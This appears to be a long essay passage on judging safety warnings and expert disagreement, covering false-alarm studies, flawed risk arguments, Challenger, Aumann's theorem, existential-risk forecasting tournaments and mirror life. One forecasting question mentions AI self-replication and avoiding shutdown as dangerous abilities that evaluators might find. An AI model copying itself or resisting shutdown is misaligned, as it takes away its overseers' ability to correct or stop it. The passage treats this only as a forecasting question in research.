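Lawless chose his cases because they were controversial, so Mazur's list included both true and false warnings. Hansen and colleagues collected only warnings that somebody had already dismissed, mostly from a few books, including Mazur's. Four out of 88 is therefore not the proportion of all warnings that are false. Similarly, a lawyer who investigates 88 alleged wrongful convictions and confirms four has learned how reliable those allegations are, but not how often courts convict innocent people.

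The two studies also defined a false alarm differently. Mazur counted a warning as false if the hazard wasn't real. Hansen and colleagues also required that a government had regulated the supposed hazard. In 1998, for example, Andrew Wakefield and others suggested in *The Lancet* that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the article's authors eventually withdrew their support for its findings. The alarm was clearly false, but health authorities had kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify it as an "unregulated alarm" and don't count it among the four.

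The last difference is in how the studies treated doubtful cases. Mazur sorted all of his into true and false. Hansen and colleagues called a warning false only if scientists had at least "high confidence", which the study defined as 67% or more, that the danger didn't exist. About a third of the 88 cases failed this test and were classed as "the jury is still out". One of these was mobile phones. Most reviews had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but by 2013 few studies had followed people for longer. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization then found no increase in brain tumours even among people who had used phones for ten years or more. Other cases in this category may also turn out to be false alarms, or they may turn out to be real dangers.

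| Warning | What later evidence suggests | If the only question is whether the danger was real | In the count of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin gives people bladder cancer | It almost certainly doesn't | False alarm | False alarm |
| The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism | It doesn't | False alarm | Not counted, because no government restricted it |
| Mobile phones cause brain tumours | Uncertain in 2013, improbable now | Depends on when someone judges it | Not counted, because the evidence was unsettled |
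| Acid rain damages forests | It damaged some | Partly true | Not counted, because the danger was real |

The last row also shows how much a warning's accuracy can depend on its wording. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had not visibly harmed most American forests but had damaged spruce and fir at high altitudes. A warning about mountain spruce was therefore right, while a prediction of widespread damage was exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner count this case among the "real risks", which make up roughly another third of the 88.

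Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticizes this part of the classification. He agrees that counting false alarms is an excellent idea, but argues that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, statistical associations as proven causes, and the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent danger as a "real risk", which could also explain why they found so few false alarms.

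We can't tell from Cox's criticism how many of the 88 cases Hansen and Tickner misclassified. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare. Even if they sorted every case correctly, their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" doesn't follow. They suggest that regulators have mostly tried to avoid false alarms and have therefore demanded a lot of evidence before acting. If so, we would expect few false alarms. Regulators would raise more if they acted on weaker evidence, and nobody can tell from this count how many more.

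The 88 cases are better evidence about people who dismiss warnings. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to deny that their products were hazardous, whether or not they were. Others had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. So if the proponent says that people are always raising false alarms about chemistry demonstrations, the head should ask for a list of them and check what happened in each case.

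### What this means for a new warning

Mazur's 18 out of 31 is 58%. If his cases were a random sample, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. But he included only warnings that became national controversies, which leaves out those that everybody accepted at once or nobody noticed. For a new public dispute about technology and health, it's reasonable to start from roughly even odds that the warning is right, then adjust for its source. A 50% chance of most disasters is much too high to ignore.

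The head can't use the 58% as the prior in the calculation for the five teachers. That figure is the probability of danger after a warning, so it corresponds to the result of the calculation. Applying the objectors' likelihood ratios to it would count their warnings twice.

Mazur's total is also not enough to work out how good the people who gave the warnings were at detecting danger, because that depends on how common harmful technologies are. Suppose one new technology in ten is seriously harmful. The warnings then raised the odds of harm from 1:9 to 18:13, a likelihood ratio of about 12.5, which would make these people very good judges. If half of all new technologies are harmful, the ratio is only 1.4, and the warnings were weak evidence of danger. To choose between these possibilities, a researcher would need a list of technologies that nobody warned about and a count of how many later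 did harm.

A school's own records are a better guide to the risk of a demonstration with alcohol than either study. An unprecedented danger is harder to judge, because in most of the cases in both studies, people could compare a warning with later evidence of the same kind of harm.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Assurances are more difficult to count, because people rarely record the safe things that someone correctly called safe. But an assurance that comes with a calculation can be examined in another way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

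P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

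The table repeats the sum for other claims, with the same two chances of one in a thousand.

| Risk the report claims | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Possible flaws in an argument hardly matter when the risk it claims is large, but they account for nearly all of the risk when the claimed risk is tiny. In that case, only checking the argument better can reduce the risk, and a more impressive calculation by the same method can't.

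The effect can be large in a classroom too. Suppose the proponent calculates that the vapour will reach the flame in one lesson in a million, but there is a 5% chance that he has forgotten something important, such as somebody refilling the hot dish. If one lesson in fifty would go wrong in that case, the overall risk is about one in a thousand.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions, in which a journal withdraws an article. In a large database of biomedical research, about six articles in 100,000 had been retracted. Based on a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit.

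Ord and colleagues also looked for mistakes in calculations. In hospitals, where an error can kill, staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. A sample of articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11% of statistical results. They took one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. But most of the errors in the journals came from rounding or copying, and many of these leave the conclusion unchanged. The formula uses the chance of a flaw that would make the reassurance unreliable, which may be much lower than these error rates.

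An argument can also fail even if its calculations are correct. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation from mistakes in the model of the situation and in the underlying theory. The physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth.

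The hardest number to estimate is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a lottery. Someone who calculates that Bob has a tiny chance of winning may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or it may be fixed. But the possibility of a mistake doesn't make Bob more likely to win, because the lottery is no more likely to be fixed in his favour than in anyone else's. Someone who discovers that a safety argument is worthless should return to whatever they believed before hearing it. They may have put the chance of disaster at 20% for using an untested fuel in front of teenagers, and at practically zero for dropping a pencil.

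Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil to answer the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible way for that to happen, not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out.

They also admit their own argument may be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

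### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

A 1999 study used this reasoning to put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States at no more than two in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the study's limit on the risk.

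In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. Nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth, so people would find their planet intact even if such disasters were common. Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument with estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

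This shows that experts can miss a serious gap in an argument about the survival of the planet. But the corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the gap had not concealed a danger. One case is weak evidence about what usually happens, though it does show that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN in Geneva was about to start when Ord and colleagues wrote. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three layers of argument that it was safe. Several theories imply that any tiny black holes it might make would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would then have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can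 still see.

Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in a million. But shared mistakes can remove most of this benefit, as with the objectors. If a mistake that ruined all three at once had a one in a thousand chance of happening, they would fail together about one time in a thousand.

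In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when a calculated risk is so low, the chance that the calculation is wrong is much greater than the risk. No safety argument is reliable enough to justify treating 10⁻⁴⁰ as the full probability of disaster.

To work out how low the risk would have to be for the project to go ahead, Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that an average of up to 1,000 deaths would be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume the probability was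 that low without further argument.

This is the weakest part of their case. Even if the safety argument failed, the Earth would be in danger only if the collider could make black holes, they didn't evaporate, and they grew quickly. All three were speculative, and 0.15% seems a high estimate for all three together. But a lower figure needed reasons, and physicists had spent most of their effort on the calculation itself. The collider has produced collisions without harm since 2009, but that was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

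### Igniting the atmosphere, and Castle Bravo

During the Second World War, some physicists designing the atomic bomb worried that it might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have preferred slavery under the Nazis to taking that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

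Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a secret 1946 report. The reaction could spread only if the burning air produced energy faster than it lost energy as radiation. No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every collision would cause a reaction and chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air grew hotter. At temperatures that only enormous bombs could produce, losses were about 1.6 times gains, but a further effect would then carry away more energy.

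"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", written after the first three atomic bombs had exploded, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere. It also said that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable.

The atmosphere did not ignite, so their conclusion was right for the bombs that have been built. But one correct answer can't show how reliable such calculations are. Even with a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, everyone would have survived 99 times in 100. A better reason to trust their calculation is that they exaggerated the danger at every uncertain step, so most of their errors would have made the air seem more flammable than it is.

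On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of five or six megatons, but it produced 15 megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. It remains the largest American nuclear explosion, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history of the test. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

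About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would contribute to the explosion. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to add very little, but it provided much of the energy. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a mistake in a model. The physicists understood the theory but had left an important reaction out of their description of the bomb.

Castle Bravo shows that excellent scientists can be badly wrong in their own field even when they know lives are at stake. An error of a factor of 2.5 would have used up the smallest margin in the 1946 report. But Castle Bravo doesn't show that the 1946 report was wrong about the atmosphere, because the bomb's designers were predicting the most probable yield, while that report calculated the worst case. The proponent can learn from this to ask both how far he expects the vapour to spread and how far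 it could spread if everything he is unsure about goes against him.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets after a freezing night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The evening before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol agreed at first and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

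NASA officials objected when Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, and one said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. A company executive later told a hearing that the engineers "could not prove that it was unsafe to fly" in colder weather.

Allan McDonald, who represented Thiokol at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that much of the data was inconclusive. One of the worst leaks of hot gas past a seal had occurred on one of the warmest launches. But when the Commission later compared every flight, including those with no damage, it found that the seals had shown heat damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Nobody had shown that comparison to the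 people who decided whether to launch.

Suppose the engineers' data had been so poor that it justified only tripling the estimated risk of failure. If the normal risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, the estimate would have risen to about 3 in 100. That would be far from proof that the launch would fail, but an excellent reason to wait for a warmer day.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure on each shuttle flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful missions before the disaster gave little reason to prefer either estimate, since even a risk of 1 in 100 gives a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row. The shuttles' full record of 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster, fits the engineers' estimate much better. Under that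 estimate, the chance of at least two disasters was 39%, compared with about one in a million under the managers' estimate.

So the engineers were right about both the seals and the general level of risk. But one famous accident can't show that objectors are usually right, because people forget the warnings that came before safe flights. The engineers were also unusually well qualified to judge, since they worked on the part they were worried about. And the disagreement between experts and managers doesn't fully explain the launch. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know all the facts, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known them. It also found that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat a faulty joint as an acceptable risk.

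The most useful lesson of the case is about the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither can prove its case. On the evening before the launch, nobody could prove whether the seals would fail or hold. Because the engineers had to prove danger, the lack of proof counted in favour of launching. If NASA had required proof of safety, the same evidence would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

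Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be well, because sending home someone with a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Delaying a launch does much less harm than losing a crew, so the side that wanted to launch Challenger should have had to show that the seals would work in the cold.

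His main example is artificial intelligence. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing talk of an AI catastrophe as fearmongering, and argues that when the possible loss is so great, people need very strong grounds for rejecting a warning. This is a good reason to investigate the warning, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more probable.

An objector could abuse this rule by exaggerating the loss, and Price answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. It's also fair to ask them how the harm could plausibly occur. Boisjoly could explain that cold rubber doesn't seal a joint properly, just as one of the four colleagues can explain how vapour travels along a bench.

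Neither she nor the proponent can prove what will happen in front of the class on Friday. But waiting a week would do little harm, and a burn could scar a child for life, so he should have to test the vapour before he lights the burner.

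## Whether exchanging reasons ends the disagreement

While they wait for the vapour test, the head teacher could ask the proponent and one objector to talk until they agree. According to a well-known theorem, two ideal reasoners would succeed.

### Aumann's theorem

Two people have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. A fact is common knowledge between them if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and haven't told each other what it was.

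Suppose the teacher and a colleague both start with a 10% probability of danger, and each privately runs one small trial. A bad result multiplies the odds of danger by 4, and a good result divides them by 4. His trial goes well, so he now says 2.7%. Hers flares up, so she says 31%. Each can use the other's figure to work out how the other's trial went. The two results cancel, and both return to 10%.

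Sometimes agreement takes longer. Suppose a technician picks one of nine numbered bottles of fuel at random, and everyone knows that only bottles 3 and 4 are dangerous. The technician tells the teacher whether the number is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and tells the colleague whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both know how the numbers were grouped for the other. The bottle is number 1, so the teacher hears "1–3" and the colleague hears "1–4". They then take turns stating the probability that the bottle is dangerous.

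| Speaker | Probability stated | What both can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1/3 | It isn't 7, 8 or 9, or he would have said 0 |
| Colleague | 1/2 | It isn't 5 or 6, or she would have said 0 |
| Teacher | 1/3 | It isn't 4, or he would now be certain of danger |
| Colleague | 1/3 | They agree |

In the third row the teacher only repeats himself, yet his colleague learns something, because he has stuck to his figure after hearing hers.

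The proof of the theorem uses the same idea. Once both opinions are common knowledge, the conversation can't narrow the set of possibilities any further, here bottles 1 to 3. The teacher would state the same probability whichever possibility was true, since otherwise his statement would have narrowed the set. His figure must therefore be the probability of danger across the whole set, calculated from the prior, and so must hers. Because they use the same prior and the same set, they get the same number.

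Two people can agree on a probability without pooling what they know. Suppose a machine is dangerous if exactly one of its two valves is open, and safe otherwise. Each valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and each person has seen a different valve. Both put the chance of danger at 50%, so they have nothing to argue about, although together they have enough information to know the answer. They would find it out only by telling each other what they saw.

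### Why real people keep disagreeing

The colleague could learn from the teacher's repeated "1/3" because she knew exactly what he would have said in every other case. If he sometimes miscalculates, or exaggerates to win the argument, she learns much less from what he says. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people have identical priors in practice, and add that whatever makes data hard to share can also make it hard for honest opinions to become common knowledge.

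*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* distinguishes the claim that rational people share a prior from the claim that they know what it is. If the colleague doesn't know the teacher's prior, she can't tell whether his 2.7% reflects a good trial or whether he was optimistic about alcohol fires to begin with.

People also fail to agree when they have enough information to do so. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) reports an experiment in which participants used information they saw directly but discounted it when they had to infer it from other people's choices. One explanation is that they were too sceptical of other people's decision-making skill. If so, the colleague will persuade the teacher more by showing him her trial than by telling him her probability.

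The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude more harshly, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, that typical disagreements are dishonest. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), they describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows, so honest people with common priors should not keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. They attribute typical disagreements to random influences on belief and to each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. They point out that people disapprove of such self-favouring priors in anyone else.

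If the teacher is 70% sure that the plan is safe and his colleague is 70% sure that it isn't, their confidence adds up to 140%, but their chances of being right can't add up to more than 100%. Over many disputes like this, at least one of them must be right less often than they expect.

Having different priors doesn't by itself justify the teacher and his colleague in continuing to disagree. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same ones. Suppose the teacher admits that he expects few accidents only because he inherited a bold temperament. His genes don't affect how flammable alcohol vapour is, and with his colleague's temperament he would have started with her estimate. He can keep his own only if he thinks his temperament is connected to the facts in a way that hers isn't.

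But we can't tell from the arithmetic who is overconfident, and some people reason better than others about a particular subject. If the teacher has been right in 70% of such disputes, his confidence is justified and hers is not. A steadfast philosopher would also say that whoever has read the evidence correctly is justified in being confident, and that the other person is not. The participants in Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment may also have underrated other people rather than overrated themselves. And someone who wrongly believes that he reasons better than his colleagues is mistaken, which is less serious than being dishonest.

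### A tournament about catastrophes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether capable people would come to agree on questions about danger. Its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 experts, most of them specialists in a relevant danger, and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. The organisers offered money for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

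The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median specialist put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

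In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on artificial intelligence and closest on nuclear war. But a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative disagreement when the event is improbable. The specialists' probability of extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this result would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is little risk of being embarrassed by events. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimates are harder to explain without bias than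 the forecasts, which anyone who expects the danger to arrive late would also make and which are therefore only weak evidence of it.

The participants hadn't fully exchanged their reasons either. Several said afterwards that they had communicated through written comments, waited more than a week for replies and barely known their teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Recruitment may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction.

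### What happened to the forecasts

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on them. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, the specialists by more. The specialists had expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

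The specialists had assigned each of four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes had much the same cause, faster progress than either group expected, so together they should count for little more than a single outcome. They are also evidence about how quickly AI would improve rather than about whether it would kill anyone.

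Across all participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so an outsider can't yet use that accuracy to choose between the groups. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason not to pick a side.

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for regular forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons in the first three surveys. Panel members rate the impact they expect AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from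 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months. New AI systems that appeared during that time may have narrowed it, which four months of argument in 2022 had failed to do, but the surveys can't establish why people changed their ratings.

By then the superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The published highlights give no matching median for superforecasters, so they don't show whether the 2022 gap has closed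 for that risk.

### Looking for the crux

The institute's follow-up to the tournament came closer to a full exchange of reasons. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The participants read, argued, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

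| Question | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

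The gap in the first two rows shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group moved. Many participants didn't credit the arguments for their change. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. One of the two answers could still change a person's estimate a lot. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is 0.12%, and he thinks there is a 5% chance of such a finding, which would raise his estimate about eightfold, to 1%. He expects no such finding, and without one his estimate would fall slightly, to about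 0.07%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also did not differ mainly about the next few years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did, who wanted demonstrations.

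The distrust of long arguments has a mathematical basis. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 33%. But a reader of the results pointed out that the worried group had summarised its own position as survival requiring many things to go right. If survival requires five things with the same chances, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. The two sides can do the same arithmetic and still disagree about whether it is catastrophe or survival that depends on several things happening.

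The worried group's failure to persuade proven forecasters is a reason for the group to check its argument again. Another reader thought it was a very strong sign that the argument was not good enough. But the forecasters had proved themselves on questions about the next year or two, and the tournament showed no link between that skill and views about the rest of the century.

Other scholars have had more success with this kind of joint project, in which opponents usually design a study together. About 34% of those questioned for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The opponents rarely gave up their original theories, but they often learned the conditions under which each theory held.

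### When reasons did change minds

Giving reasons can work well when people lack facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* builds on an earlier finding that conversations with an AI about the evidence substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those people were not experts who already knew the other side's case, so the dispute over mirror life is a better comparison. The people who changed their minds in that dispute were specialists with a stake in the answer.

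Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, though some biologists hoped to, partly from curiosity and partly because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which could make them useful as drugs.

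In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating such a bacterium. They published the warning in *Science* as *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. The group wrote that it had been sceptical of the danger at first.

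They argue that a mirror bacterium could escape many of the body's defences, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to attack it. It could also live outside a laboratory, where people had assumed it would starve, by feeding on nutrients that have no left or right form. It might therefore spread and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

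The discussion about mirror cells resembles the situation in Aumann's theorem much more than the argument over AI does. A person who knows how to build a cell may know little about immunity, and an immunologist may never have wondered what a mirror cell could eat. When they talked, each learned facts the other already knew, and they could check many of the steps in the argument against published experiments. The worried and sceptical groups in the AI project mostly knew each other's arguments already.

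Adamala's change of mind is also stronger evidence than a bystander's warning. Suppose a researcher who hopes to build something would call it dangerous half the time if it is dangerous, but only 5% of the time if it is safe. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with 4 for one of the careful chemistry teachers. Multiplying the ratios for all 38 signatories would overstate the evidence, though, because they worked on one shared analysis and anyone who stayed unconvinced had no reason to sign.

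Some specialists still object. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror versions of enzymes, considers mirror organisms far out of reach. He argued in *Nature* in 2025 that fears about them should not stop research on mirror molecules. Much of the argument is now about which research to allow. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, could help to make drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists who met in Manchester in September 2025 disagreed about whether to allow work on one. People who agree on all the facts about a mirror ribosome can still disagree about how much useful research to give up for safety.

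Official bodies have mostly offered advice. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an independent magazine, listed mirror life among the threats it considered in setting its Doomsday Clock and complained that countries had not agreed on a plan.

### What a lasting disagreement is evidence of

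If the teacher and his colleague have talked for hours and each can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, it is less likely that either has overlooked a fact. The head can find out why they still disagree by asking each how much a spurt of flame in a trial run would change their estimate of the risk.

If both would multiply the odds of danger by four but still end up far apart, they have different priors. Her higher prior deserves extra weight if it comes from accidents she has seen, and much less if it comes from a nervous temperament. Accident records from other schools could bring their estimates closer.

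If she would multiply her odds by four and he would barely change his, they disagree about how much a trial in an empty room reveals about a lesson. The sceptics and the worried participants differed in a similar way over theoretical arguments. It would help to know how often such trials have predicted what happened in class, which can't be judged from either person's general intelligence.

Sometimes one of them has a skill that conversation can't pass on, such as the experienced colleague's sense of what fourteen-year-olds will do. The head could ask both of them to write down which pupils will lean over an unlit, empty dish, then put one in front of the class. If she names the right pupils and he doesn't, he should give her warning more weight than her stated reasons alone would justify.

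## When the objectors cannot publish their reasons

The scientists who warned against mirror life published about 300 pages of reasons, so any specialist could check them for mistakes. Some objectors can't do this, because fully explaining how an idea could be misused may show people how to misuse it. Suppose a colleague warns the teachers' magazine that one step in the demonstration could help a pupil do something far worse than burn a hand. She can explain her reasons to the teacher in private, but the magazine's readers have to take her word for it.

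### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the many types he distinguishes matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person may be able to work out the details, and just learning that a thing is possible sometimes helps. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. People who want to do harm have countless options, and they can learn from a warning which are worth pursuing.

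The type of hazard limits what an objector can safely say. If only the data are hazardous, the objector can describe the problem in general terms and leave out the quantities. If the idea itself is hazardous, even a one-sentence summary may reveal it. With an attention hazard, a warning that explains nothing can still do harm by drawing attention to the subject.

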